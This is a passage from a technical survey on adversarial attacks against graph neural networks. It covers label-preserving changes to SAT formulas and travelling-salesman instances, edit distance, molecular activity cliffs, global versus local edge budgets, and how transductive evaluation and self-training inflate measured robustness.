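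Dai and colleagues generated 15,000 graphs, 5,000 for each answer, and trained structure2vec, a GNN that passes information along the edges for a fixed number of rounds. The table gives the model's accuracy on graphs of 40 to 50 nodes. The genetic attack combines and mutates sets of edge changes, keeping those that most increase the model's error.

| Rounds | No attack | Random changes | Genetic attack |
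|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.6% | 73.6% | 59.5% |
| 3 | 96.2% | 78.6% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 82.8% | 53.7% |
| 5 | 97.9% | 85.7% | 42.5% |

With more rounds, the model did better on clean and randomly changed graphs but worse under attack, though not at every graph size. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, accuracy under the genetic attack was 39.9% with two rounds and 85.9% with five, perhaps because five rounds cover most of a small graph.

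In two examples from another attack, the attacker linked nodes that were four steps apart in the same component. The model then counted one component too few, as if the new edge had joined two separate components.

For Cora and other real networks, Dai and colleagues had no exact program to compute the correct labels after a change. They let the attacker delete only one edge, within two steps of the target, which lowered a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.0% to as low as 70.7%. They thought it very likely that such a small change left the correct labels the same, but warned that deleting two or more edges might alter them.

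### Changing a formula but not its answer

Counting components is quick, but solving some problems exactly can take impractically long. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) found ways to change instances of two such problems so that the attacker knows the new answer without solving the problem again (*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*).

One is satisfiability. Take the formula

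$$(v_1 \text{ or } v_2 \text{ or not } v_3) \text{ and } (v_1 \text{ or } v_3)$$

A Boolean formula can be written as a set of bracketed clauses, each containing literals, which are variables or their negations. The formula is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. To give the formula to a GNN, we represent it as a graph with a node for each clause and each literal, and an edge between each clause and the literals it contains. Adding a literal to a clause or removing one then adds or removes an edge.

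If an attacker knows an assignment of truth values that satisfies the formula, they can add or remove literals and keep the formula satisfiable, as long as every clause still has at least one literal that the assignment makes true. A clause is true if any of its literals is true, so the same assignment still satisfies the formula.

In the example, setting $v_1$ and $v_3$ to true and $v_2$ to false satisfies the formula. The table shows three possible changes.

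| Literals removed | New formula | Does the rule allow it? | Still satisfiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ($v_1$) and ($v_3$) | yes | yes |
| 2 | ($v_2$ or not $v_3$) and ($v_3$) | no | yes, if $v_2$ and $v_3$ are true |
| 3 | (not $v_3$) and ($v_3$) | no | no |

Two of these changes remove three of the five literals, but only one of them preserves the answer. The rule is stricter than necessary, since it forbids the change in the middle row, which would preserve the answer. Geisler and colleagues call such a rule sound, meaning that the correct answer is known for every change it allows.

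The proof holds no matter how many literals change, so the attacker's budget is not needed to keep the label correct. Geisler and colleagues instead treat the budget as a measure of how far the test formulas may differ from the training data.

One attack on NeuroSAT, a GNN from 2019, was allowed to change 5% of the literals in formulas with 10 to 40 variables. Accuracy on satisfiable formulas fell from 79% to 26% after a single gradient step, and to below 20% after the full attack. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to 74%. Changing a well-chosen 0.2% of the literals was enough to bring accuracy below 50%.

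Unsatisfiable formulas need a different rule. For example, the attacker may remove literals as long as no clause becomes empty, because removing a literal never makes a clause easier to satisfy. This attack fooled NeuroSAT in 30% of cases.

The attacked formulas were harder mostly for NeuroSAT, not for solvers in general. Geisler and colleagues tested two conventional solvers on larger formulas, with 50 to 100 variables. On satisfiable formulas, the attacks raised the average solving time from 0.132 to 0.139 milliseconds for one solver and from 0.098 to 0.138 milliseconds for the other. Both solved the attacked unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals.

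Further training on attacked formulas slightly raised accuracy on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas together, from 50.0% to 54.0% under attack and from 89.1% to 89.6% on clean formulas.

### Adding a city to a shortest tour

The other problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the attacker adds a city $Z$. Visiting it between cities $A$ and $B$ adds a detour of

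$$\delta(A,B) = w(A,Z) + w(B,Z) - w(A,B)$$

where $w$ is the distance between two cities. Suppose the shortest tour of the old cities has length $c$ and goes directly from $P$ to $Q$. If the detour between $P$ and $Q$ is smaller than between any other pair of old cities, the shortest new tour is the old one with $Z$ inserted between $P$ and $Q$.

This holds because any tour of the enlarged set visits $Z$ between two old cities, $R$ and $S$. Removing $Z$ shortens the tour by $\delta(R,S)$ and leaves a tour of the old cities, which has length at least $c$. The tour with $Z$ therefore has length at least $c + \delta(R,S)$, which is at least $c + \delta(P,Q)$. Inserting $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives a tour of length exactly $c + \delta(P,Q)$.

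For example, four cities at the corners of a square with 10 km sides have a shortest tour of 40 km. We add a city 1 km inside the midpoint of the southern side. Visiting it between the two southern cities adds 0.2 km to the route, while the next smallest detour, between opposite corners, adds 1.3 km. The new shortest tour is therefore 40.2 km.

The attacker still has to know the shortest tour of the original cities. Geisler and colleagues obtained tours from Concorde, a conventional solver, and describe them as near-optimal, so the guarantee depends on how close those tours are to the shortest.

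One GNN tested on the traveling salesman problem decides whether a tour of at most a given length exists. The attacker added five cities to maps of 20 to 40 cities and adjusted the length limit so that the correct answer stayed the same. When such a tour existed, the attack fooled the GNN in most cases. A different GNN proposes a tour. With five cities added to 20-city maps, its tours were more than 2% longer than the shortest ones, roughly the same gap as a simple hand-written rule has on unattacked maps (2.3%).

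*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (2022) tests solvers without needing the optimal solution, by using changes that cannot make that solution worse. For example, shortening a road cannot lengthen the shortest tour, so a solver that returns a longer tour after the change has done worse. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes later methods that generate hard problems during training, and one that combines several models to do well on both clean and hard problems.

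### Renumbering the nodes

Renumbering the nodes of any graph preserves its meaning, because the order in which an adjacency matrix lists them is arbitrary. Renumbering can alter a large share of the matrix's entries without changing which nodes are linked, so it would look like a large attack if measured by an ordinary count of changed edges.

Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, corrected for this by choosing the renumbering that makes the two graphs most alike:

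$$\hat d(G, G') = \min_{\pi}\, d(G, \pi G')$$

Here $d$ is the ordinary number of edge changes, and $\pi G'$ is the changed graph with its nodes renumbered by $\pi$. The result is the graph edit distance, the smallest number of edges that one must add or remove to turn $G$ into a copy of $G'$ with its nodes numbered in any order.

The formula follows from three requirements. The distance must be the same for every numbering of $G'$, it must never exceed $d$, and it must otherwise be as large as possible. Any distance that meets the first two requirements is at most $d(G, \pi G')$ for every $\pi$, so it is at most the minimum over all $\pi$. This minimum also meets the first two requirements, so it is the largest distance that does.

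For example, let $G$ have three nodes and the links 1–2 and 2–3. Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 gives the links 1–2 and 1–3. This removes one link and adds another, so the ordinary count is two edge changes, but the edit distance is 0.

Now compare $G$ with a graph whose only link is 1–3. Depending on the numbering, that link can join any of the three pairs.

| The single link joins | Edge changes from $G$ |
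|---|---|
| 1 and 3, as given | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 |

The edit distance is 1, because removing either link from $G$ leaves one linked pair and one isolated node.

When we renumber nodes, each node keeps its features. If no two nodes have the same features and the attacker cannot change them, only one numbering matches. The edit distance then equals the ordinary count, so the correction makes no difference for attacks on edges.

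### Predictions that must change with the numbering

Schuchardt and colleagues also changed how predictions are compared. If a model has to mark the middle node of $G$, the correct output is "end, middle, end". After we swap node numbers 1 and 2, the correct output is "middle, end, end". A model that still gives "end, middle, end" is now wrong about two nodes, but it would pass a robustness test that checks whether predictions stay constant.

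Their definition therefore undoes the renumbering in the output before comparing. A prediction $f(G)$ is robust if

$$d_{\text{out}}\big(f(G),\ \pi^{-1} f(\pi G')\big) \le \delta$$

for every renumbering $\pi$ and every $G'$ within the permitted number of edge changes. Here $\pi^{-1}$ reverses the renumbering, $d_{\text{out}}$ counts the nodes whose predictions differ, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. Choosing the best renumbering of the output, as for the input, would be too lenient. It would accept "end, end, middle" for $G$, which marks the wrong node.

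The same definition covers other symmetries. If a molecule rotates, the predicted forces on its atoms should rotate with it.

Deciding whether the edit distance is below a given limit is NP-hard, so checking the definition directly could take far too long on a large graph. Most GNNs don't require this check. A GCN, for example, does not use the nodes' numbers, so renumbering its input reorders its output in the same way, and $\pi^{-1} f(\pi G') = f(G')$. A proof that its predictions withstand three edge changes therefore also covers every graph within an edit distance of three.

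Schuchardt and colleagues extended such proofs to attack budgets that count adding an edge more heavily than removing one, or the reverse. For a GCN on Cora-ML, counting additions more heavily greatly increased the share of predictions they could guarantee, while the weight given to removals had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that additions do more damage. Part of the difference may come from the method, which averages predictions over randomly altered graphs. In this experiment it removed each existing edge with probability 0.8 but added each missing one with probability 0.001, which should make removals easier to withstand.

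The definition specifies the correct answer after a graph's nodes are renumbered. For edge changes that remain after renumbering, it still assumes that a few should leave the correct answer almost unchanged.

### One bond can change what a molecule does

That assumption can fail badly for molecules, which chemists can draw as graphs with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Aflatoxins B1 and B2 are toxins that moulds produce on crops such as maize and peanuts. *Aflatoxins* (2012), a review by IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, gives their formulas as C₁₇H₁₂O₆ for B1 and C₁₇H₁₄O₆ for B2. The two extra hydrogen atoms in B2 turn one double bond between carbon atoms into a single bond.

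Molecular graphs often leave out hydrogen. The two graphs then have the same atoms and links and differ only in the type of one bond. Their edit distance is 1 if it counts bond types and 0 if it ignores them.

Theumer, Henneb and colleagues (2018), in *Genotoxicity of aflatoxins and their precursors in human cells*, tested whether each toxin damages DNA. They counted a compound as genotoxic if it raised a marker of DNA damage at least 1.5-fold at doses that were not too toxic to the cells.

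| Human cell line | Lowest genotoxic concentration of B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 0.1 µM | not genotoxic |
| Liver | 1 µM | not genotoxic |
| Kidney | 10 µM | not genotoxic |

The double bond explains much of the difference. According to IARC, enzymes in the body convert B1 at that position into a reactive form that binds to DNA. The review *Biodegradation of Mycotoxins* reports that B2, which lacks the double bond, is much less toxic.

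B2 may still be harmful. *Comparative mutagenicity of aflatoxins using a Salmonella/trout hepatic enzyme activation system* (Coulombe, Shelton and colleagues, 1982) ranked it well below B1 in a bacterial test but above two other aflatoxin compounds. The European Food Safety Authority's *Risk assessment of aflatoxins in food* found too little evidence from living animals to give B2 its own potency, so as a precaution it treats B2 as equal in potency to B1. But if the label records the result of Theumer and colleagues' test, the edit changes the correct answer from "genotoxic" to "not genotoxic".

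In chemistry, an activity cliff is a pair of similar molecules with very different potency against the same biological target. According to *How effective are contrastive learning-based approaches for activity-cliff prediction?*, replacing one atom can change how strongly a molecule binds to its target by a factor of ten to a thousand. *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs* (van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni, 2022) tested 24 machine-learning methods on 30 targets, and all 24 performed poorly on such pairs.

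Chemistry has no rule like the one for satisfiability for identifying which bonds can be edited without changing the label, so someone has to measure the altered molecule. Without that measurement, a proof that a prediction is robust doesn't show that it is still correct. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) presents an exact method for determining whether edge changes can alter a GNN's prediction. One of its test sets is MUTAG, a collection of molecules labeled by whether they cause mutations in bacteria. If the permitted changes include one that makes a mutagenic molecule harmless, a proof that the prediction stays "mutagenic" guarantees an over-robust example, because the model's prediction for the altered molecule is wrong.

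## Limits on edge changes: the whole graph or each node

There is no rule like the one for satisfiability for node classification in networks like Cora, so researchers still limit how many edges an attacker may change. A global budget limits the total number of changes across the graph but lets the attacker decide where to make them, while a local budget limits the number at each node. The choice of budget affects how vulnerable a model looks and what it learns if it is trained on attacked graphs.

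### How far a global budget goes

Cora-ML has 2,810 papers and 7,981 links, an average of 5.68 neighbours per paper. Five percent of the links is 399, but Gosch and colleagues' 2023 study of adversarial training equates a 5% budget on this network with 798 changes. That is 5% of 15,962, the number of nonzero entries in the adjacency matrix, which records each link twice. *Unnoticeable Community Deception via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) counts each changed link once by halving the difference between the original and altered matrices. The attack rate is the same whether links are counted once or twice, as long as the changes and the total are counted the same way.

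Even 399 changes are 70 times the average degree. The table shows some ways to use them, based on the earlier result that a paper whose $d$ neighbours all share its class needs $d + 1$ changes before another class has the majority.

| Where the changes go | Changes per paper | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the network | 0.28 | 2,810 |
| Papers with 6 neighbours | 7 | 57 |
| Papers with 2 neighbours | 3 | 133 |
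| One paper | 399 | 1 |

The first row counts both ends of each changed link, and the others count only one. If the attacker links two targets of different classes, the change counts toward both, so the middle rows could cover up to twice as many papers.

An attacker who wants to lower accuracy has no reason to spread the changes evenly. Gosch and colleagues attacked a GCN on Cora-ML with global budgets of 10% and 25% and compared the number of changes at each misclassified paper with its number of neighbours. They write that a majority of the successfully attacked papers had more changes than neighbours, though in the caption of their plot they write only "a notable amount". A paper with one neighbour needs only two changes to be included. In the synthetic graphs, making more changes at a node than it had neighbours often altered its true class, so some of these successes may not have been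 errors by the model.

### An attack that obeys both limits

Local budgets were already common in attacks on single nodes and in robustness guarantees. Attacks on many nodes at once had only global budgets, apart from one slow workaround that attacked the nodes one after another. Gosch and colleagues therefore developed LR-BCD, which adds local budgets to PR-BCD, an earlier global attack.

Let $P_{uv}$ be 1 if the attacker changes the pair $u, v$ and 0 otherwise. The attacked graph is then

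$$A'_{uv} = A_{uv} + (1 - 2A_{uv})\,P_{uv}$$

which adds a link where there was none and removes one where there was. During the search, as in PGD, $P_{uv}$ can take any value from 0 to 1. A value of 0.3 means a new link with weight 0.3, or an existing link whose weight has fallen to 0.7. The attack repeats these steps 400 times:

1. Draw a random block of node pairs and ignore the rest. On Cora-ML, a block has 500,000 of the 3.9 million pairs, which saves memory.
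2. Raise or lower each $P_{uv}$ in the block by following the gradient of the model's loss. Call the results $S_{uv}$.
3. Project the results back within the budgets.
4. Keep the pairs with the highest values and replace at least half of the block with new random pairs.

PR-BCD and LR-BCD differ mainly in the projection. PR-BCD has only a global budget, so it can efficiently find the permitted values closest to $S$. Adding a local budget for each node makes this hard, because each edge change counts toward the budgets of both its nodes. LR-BCD instead goes through the node pairs from the highest value to the lowest and accepts each one that still fits within the global budget and both nodes' local budgets.

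Suppose the global budget is 2 and each node's local budget is half its degree, rounded down. Paper A has 2 neighbours, B has 4, C has 3, D has 1 and E has 6, so their local budgets are 1, 2, 1, 0 and 3. The gradient step has given values to four possible new links.

| Link | Value | Budget left: global | Budget left: the two papers | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.9 | 2 | A 1, B 2 | yes |
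| A–E | 0.8 | 1.1 | A 0.1, E 3 | no |
| D–E | 0.7 | 1.1 | D 0, E 3 | no |
| B–C | 0.6 | 1.1 | B 1.1, C 1 | yes |

After the last round, LR-BCD goes through the list again and counts each link as a full 1. It again accepts A–B and B–C, which uses up the global budget. Without local budgets, it would choose A–B and A–E, and paper A would gain as many links as it had neighbours.

The table follows the study's pseudocode, which skips a link that does not fit. The main text instead keeps a fraction of the link, so A–E would retain a small value during the search, but the final selection is the same here. The printed definition of the permitted graphs also contains a slip. Unlike the projection, which counts every change, the definition adds up a node's changes, so additions and removals can cancel, and then gives 1 if the sum is nonzero and 0 otherwise. It would therefore not restrict any node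 with a local budget of at least 1.

The local budget in most of the experiments is also half the degree, rounded down. A paper with one neighbour has a budget of zero, so the attacker cannot remove its link or add another. In the toy network, papers 1 and 6 each have one neighbour, so the attacker cannot add the link between them that changed the prediction for paper 1. The attacker could still link paper 2 to paper 5, which would reach paper 1 through its neighbour.

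The rule also stops the attacker from linking a target to papers that have only one link, which a GCN would give extra weight. Nodes with few links are the easiest to attack, so part of the improvement under local limits comes from excluding them as targets, whether or not an attack would have changed their true class.

### What the local limit does to measured accuracy

The table gives the accuracy of an ordinarily trained GCN in Gosch and colleagues' experiments, with a global budget of 25%. The last network is a synthetic block model in which links between classes are more common than links within them.

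| Network | No attack | Global and local limits | Global limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Pubmed | 77.4% | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Block model | 62.0% | 45.1% | 47.1% |

On the three citation networks, accuracy was between 7 and 14 percentage points higher with the local limit than without it. The difference was much smaller with smaller budgets. With a 5% budget, accuracy on Cora-ML was 66.0% with the local limit and 66.2% without it, probably because few nodes had reached their limits.

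These percentages refer to the links of the test nodes, not of the whole graph. The Cora-ML test set has about 281 papers. If they have the average number of neighbours, a budget of 25% allows about 200 changes. Under the global limit alone, these changes made the GCN misclassify about 125 more test papers, or one for every 1.6 changes. The attack was efficient on average, even though it gave some papers more changes than they had neighbours.

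The order reverses on the block model, where the attack with only the global limit did less damage. This may be chance, since the two-point gap is smaller than the standard errors (4.5 and 4.8 points) and the usual order returns at a budget of 10%. It may also be because neither attack always finds the most damaging changes. An attacker that did would never do worse without the local limit, because every change that satisfies both limits also satisfies the global one.

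Results for GAT show this more clearly. With a 25% budget on Cora-ML, its accuracy was 27.1% under both limits and 33.1% under the global limit alone. Accuracy was also lower under both limits on Citeseer, Cora and, narrowly, Pubmed. PR-BCD must therefore have missed changes that its budget allowed and that would have done more damage. The difference between the two attacks reflects both how well each one searches and what the local limit forbids.

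A stronger search gives a better estimate of the limit's effect. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) used a genetic algorithm, as Dai and colleagues had in 2018, but scored each candidate attack directly by the model's accuracy. The search needs no gradients. The version with local limits adapted LR-BCD's projection, ranking edges by how often they appear among the current candidates. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN on Cora-ML.

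| Budget | EvA, global only | EvA, both limits | PR-BCD, global only | LR-BCD, both limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69.0% | 69.8% | 73.2% | 75.9% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 56.1% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| 20% | 35.4% | 52.9% | 47.2% | 57.4% |

With a global budget of 10%, the local limit made a difference of 14 points in accuracy for EvA but only 6 for the gradient-based attacks, so comparing PR-BCD with LR-BCD understated the local limit's effect. EvA with both limits still did more damage than PR-BCD with only the global limit. Under the local limit, doubling the global budget from 10% to 20% lowered accuracy by only 3 points, presumably because the local budgets of the most useful nodes were already used up.

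The two studies set their limits as percentages of different totals, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Gosch and colleagues use half the sum of the test nodes' degrees, about 800 on Cora-ML. Akhondzadeh and colleagues use the number of edges that touch an attacked node, about 1,500 for a test set of the same size. In their formula, each change appears to count twice, which would roughly cancel the difference, but in their text it counts once.

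They also describe the local limit as a cap on how much a node's degree may grow. Taken literally, this cap is looser than LR-BCD's rule, because an attacker could replace all of a paper's neighbours without increasing its degree.

### How the limits used in training shape the model

In adversarial training, each round attacks the current model and then trains it on the attacked graph. The attack's budget determines which changes the model learns to withstand.

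Gosch and colleagues studied this with GPRGNN, a model that makes its use of links easy to inspect. It first processes each node's features separately, giving a table of scores $H$, and then computes

$$\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{10}\gamma_k\,\hat A^{k} H\Big)$$

Here $\hat A$ is the adjacency matrix weighted as in a GCN, with a link from each node to itself. Multiplying by it $k$ times passes scores along $k$ steps. The softmax turns the results into probabilities. The model learns the weights $\gamma_k$, so $\gamma_0$ shows how much it relies on a node's own features, and the other weights show how it uses scores passed along more steps.

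When GPRGNN was trained against attacks with only a global limit, the weights for zero and two steps, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$, dominated. $\gamma_4$ mattered a little, and the weights for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. Two steps can lead to a neighbour and back, so Gosch and colleagues interpret these weights as showing that the model relies mainly on each node's own features. On the karate club network, the trained model almost ignored the links, but it kept using them when training included local limits.

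This makes sense because if an attacker can replace a node's whole neighbourhood, its links are poor evidence and the model does well to ignore them. If the attacker can make at most half as many changes as the node has links, at least two thirds of its links after the attack are original, so the neighbours remain informative.

The training limits also changed how the model combined scores. After ordinary training, the model made the scores of linked nodes more similar, which suits networks with strong homophily. After training with only a global limit, it emphasised differences between a node and its neighbours. With local limits, it still made linked nodes' scores more similar but also used some of these differences.

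The model that still uses links would not necessarily do better in a robustness test. The table gives GPRGNN's accuracy after training with both limits and then after training with only the global limit. The attacks had a budget of 25%.

| Network | No attack | Attack with both limits | Attack with global limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 73.7% / 72.6% | 70.1% / 68.5% | 60.9% / 64.3% |
| Cora | 82.4% / 79.9% | 70.0% / 72.1% | 60.9% / 66.3% |
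| Cora-ML | 83.3% / 82.5% | 74.4% / 76.7% | 60.8% / 69.0% |
| Pubmed | 80.5% / 80.4% | 74.7% / 76.3% | 59.9% / 68.8% |

Gosch and colleagues used the Citeseer results to argue that each model is more robust to the kind of attack it trained on. But on the other three networks, training with only the global limit gave better results against both attacks, though the differences in the third column are small compared with the standard errors. This training lowered accuracy without an attack by at most 2.5 points.

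The small loss of accuracy could mean that the model still used links, but it could also be a result of the training method. Both models also learned from labels that an earlier GNN had predicted for the unlabelled papers. The part that processes features could have learned information about the links from these labels, and would then stay fairly accurate even if the final model ignored the links.

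Ngo and colleagues report an extreme case in which the defence GNNGuard removed every edge from Chameleon, the network of Wikipedia pages. All attacks then had a success rate of zero, which on its own would make the defence look perfect.

Training without local limits can also make a model less accurate under the kind of attack it was trained to resist. On Arxiv, the large citation network, GPRGNN trained with only a global limit had 44.4% accuracy under a 10% attack of that kind, compared with 50.3% after ordinary training and 48.4% after training with local limits.

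### Half the degree is a convention

Gosch and colleagues found half of a node's degree to be a reasonable local budget on every network except Arxiv, where they used a quarter. They say there is no clear way to find the best value and that experts in each application should set it.

If all of a node's neighbours share its class, changing half as many links as it has neighbours always leaves that class with a majority. But many nodes have neighbours from more than one class. The table shows the rule applied to nodes with average features in the synthetic graphs at $K = 1$, where each change lowers the log-odds of the original class by 1.44.

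| Neighbours in own class | In the other class | Local budget | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.82 | 3.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3.38 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.94 | −0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.94 |

The last two nodes change class within the limit. The second node keeps its class only because its features are average. Its neighbourhood is evenly split after the attack, so its class depends on its features, which point to the wrong class for about 31% of nodes at this value of $K$. But for a node with very informative features, the limit may rule out many changes that would have preserved the class.

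Limiting changes to half a node's degree can also misrepresent what a real attacker can do. Someone who opens a bank account and makes one payment could make ten more the next day, but this limit would not allow even one. A fraudster also has good reason to concentrate changes on the few accounts that matter, and may control some of them completely.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues describe an attacker who buys 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence other users. They simulated this on Arxiv by choosing 1,000 random nodes for the attacker to control and 1,500 as targets. With a budget of 1%, EvA reduced accuracy to 59.3%. It would be more realistic to let this attacker change any link of the purchased accounts but none between other users. The definition of robustness in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) allows for this by including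 a list of the node pairs that the attacker can change, in addition to global and local budgets.

A global budget alone is also useful for guarantees. If no set of ten changes anywhere in the graph can alter a prediction, then no set of ten that also respects a local limit can. Gosch and colleagues' 2026 guarantee against poisoning takes this form. It covers an attacker who concentrates all the changes on one node, and it doesn't require guessing the right local budget. The drawback, as described earlier, is that such a guarantee can also cover over-robust examples.

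A successful attack is weaker evidence of vulnerability when the attacker is allowed more changes. The GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell to 38.0% when the attacker could completely rewire some papers' citation links, but this doesn't show that a more restricted attacker could do the same damage.

### Budgets in studies from 2025 and 2026

Many recent studies of attacks on whole networks still use only a global budget. Xue and colleagues set only a maximum attack rate in their main poisoning tests. *GJDNet* (2026) tests its proposed defence at attack rates of up to 25%. Research on attacks that hide groups of connected nodes does the same. *Attacking and Securing Community Detection* (2025) sets one limit on the total number of changed edges and presents it as a way to keep the attacked graph similar to the original.

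Attacks on single nodes have a budget for each target, but its size varies. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) allows as many changes as the target has neighbours, and says that this common setting keeps the changes unnoticeable. This budget is about twice what LR-BCD would allow at the same node.

*RGDM* (2026), another defence paper, uses both kinds of budget, but in separate tests. Metattack and PGD may change a share of all edges, while Nettack may make a fixed number of changes per target. The Nettack targets all have more than 10 neighbours, so good results on them are weak evidence that the defence protects the typical paper in a citation graph, which has far fewer links and is easier to attack.

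Attacks that add nodes need a different kind of local limit. *Attack by Unlearning* (2026) adds fake nodes equal to 5% of the training graph and gives each one up to five links. A training graph of 1,000 nodes would therefore gain 50 fake nodes with up to 250 links in total. The limit applies only to the fake nodes, so all 50 could link to the same real node.

The number of changes allowed per target can affect which graphs look most vulnerable. Ngo and colleagues averaged the results of seven attacks on four undefended models. With one change per target, attacks succeeded on 34% of targets in graphs where linked nodes usually differ in class, and on 28% in graphs where they usually share one. With five changes, the order reversed, with success rates of 47% and 52% respectively.

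## Testing on nodes the model saw in training

Generous edge budgets can make a model look weaker than it is, but many robustness tests also make models look safer by including the test nodes in the training graph. Researchers usually use Cora, Citeseer and similar networks this way, which is called transductive learning. In an evasion test, the attacker changes this graph only after training, so the defender already has a clean copy of everything the attacker alters.

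Gosch and colleagues (2023) showed that a defence can use this copy to get a perfect robustness score. The eight earlier studies of adversarial training for GNNs that they listed all used the transductive setting.

### A defence that stores the graph

Let $f$ be any trained GNN, $G$ the clean graph and $B(G)$ the set of changed graphs that the budget permits. Write $E(f, G')$ for the number of test nodes that $f$ misclassifies when its input is $G'$. The number of errors under the worst permitted attack is then

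$$E_{\text{adv}}(f) = \max_{G' \in B(G)} E(f, G')$$

A wrapper around $f$ can store the graph $G$ during training and pass it to $f$ at test time, ignoring the input. The wrapped model $\tilde f$ then satisfies $\tilde f(G') = f(G)$ for every $G'$.

**Proposition 1.** For any GNN $f$, $E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f) = E(\tilde f, G) = E(f, G)$.

This holds because $f$ receives $G$ no matter which graph the attacker submits, so its predictions never change. The wrapped model therefore makes $E(f, G)$ errors on every graph in $B(G)$, and the maximum is also $E(f, G)$, which makes the model perfectly robust. It is also exactly as accurate as before on the clean graph, because there the wrapper replaces $G$ with itself.

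**Proposition 2.** Let $f^*$ be a GNN that makes the fewest possible errors on the clean graph, and suppose the attacker may also leave the graph unchanged. Then no GNN makes fewer errors under attack than the wrapped version of $f^*$.

This follows because an attacker who does nothing already causes $E(f, G)$ errors, so for any $f$

$$E_{\text{adv}}(f) \ge E(f, G) \ge E(f^*, G) = E_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f^*)$$

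Adversarial training aims to minimise $E_{\text{adv}}$, which is normally hard because each candidate model has its own worst attack. In the transductive setting, a defender can solve this problem with ordinary training and a stored graph. Unlike the first proposition, the second assumes that ordinary training finds the best model for the test nodes, even though the defender lacks their labels.

In the toy citation network, the wrapper would drop the attacker's link between papers 1 and 6 because the stored graph does not contain it. The defender could get the same result by saving the six predictions once and repeating them after any attack. Gosch and colleagues use this approach to show that a perfect score in such a test does not show how a model would handle new data. They do not recommend it as a defence.

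### Why the argument fails for new nodes

In the inductive setting, new nodes join after training. Let $G^+$ be the training graph with these nodes added. A defender wants few errors on the new nodes, averaged over the ways the graph might grow:

$$\mathbb{E}_{G^+}\Big[\max_{G' \in B(G^+)} E(f, G')\Big]$$

where $E$ now counts only errors on new nodes. (The printed formula applies the model to the clean graph inside the maximum, which must be a slip, since the attack would then have no effect.)

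The proof of the first proposition depends on giving $f$ the clean graph that the attacker changed. That graph is now $G^+$, which did not exist during training. The wrapper can supply only $G$, which does not contain the nodes that $f$ has to classify.

Suppose paper 7 joins the toy network. It contains both words and has a genuine link to paper 2, and the attacker links it to paper 6. The stored graph does not include paper 7, so it cannot show which link is genuine. The table gives the scores from the single GCN layer in the background section.

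| Links of paper 7 that the defence keeps | Neural-network score | Theory score |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only the link to paper 2 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Only the last choice gives "neural networks", the class that the genuine link supports. To make that choice, a defence needs a general way to recognise suspicious links, and a robustness test should measure how well it recognises them.

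In an inductive test, a defender who has stored the training graph can still undo any change to an edge between two training nodes. Akhondzadeh and colleagues therefore restricted EvA, their genetic attack, to changing edges that have at least one end at a node under attack.

Gosch and colleagues' definition also covers graphs in which the old nodes gain and lose links over time. In these graphs, the stored copy goes out of date. Restoring it would remove genuine new links along with forged ones, and could make the model over-robust if the genuine links had changed a node's true class.

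### How self-training leaks the answers

Real defences do not contain such a wrapper, but some come close through self-training, a standard way to use unlabelled nodes. A first model trains on the labelled nodes and predicts a class for each of the others. A second model then trains on all the nodes, treating these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as real labels.

Adversarial training, which trains the model on freshly attacked graphs, is easy to combine with this. If nodes 1 to $m$ have labels $y_i$ and the remaining nodes have pseudo-labels $\hat y_i$, the second model's weights $\theta$ solve

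$$\min_\theta \max_{G' \in B(G)} \Big[\sum_{i \le m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, y_i\big) + \sum_{i > m} \ell\big(f_\theta(G')_i,\, \hat y_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the training loss. The model's input is the attacked graph $G'$, but the first model computed the pseudo-labels from the clean graph $G$. In transductive learning, the unlabelled nodes include the test nodes. The second model therefore trains on the very nodes it will later face, with answers worked out before any attack.

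On Cora, this affects most of the network. Gosch and colleagues trained on 20 papers per class, validated on another 20, and tested on the rest, roughly 90% of the papers.

Gosch and colleagues trained a GCN on Cora in four ways: normally, with self-training, with adversarial training against PGD at a 10% budget, and with both. Most of the gain in accuracy under attack came from self-training. Adding adversarial training helped only slightly, and adversarial training alone could make the GCN less robust. They found the same pattern with other GNNs, with a training budget of 5%, and on Citeseer. The adversarial training method came from a 2019 study by Kaidi Xu and colleagues, and Gosch and colleagues concluded that most of the robustness reported for the method was due to self-training.

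They then replaced the GCN with GPRGNN, which can learn to rely on a node's own features and ignore its links. In both training and testing, the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contained. The model still classified between 80.6% and 81.7% of papers correctly under four different attacks, compared with 82.0% without an attack. The accuracy of a GCN trained in the same way fell rapidly.

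Gosch and colleagues explain that GPRGNN had memorised which pseudo-label went with which features. A model that ignores links would normally be much less accurate.

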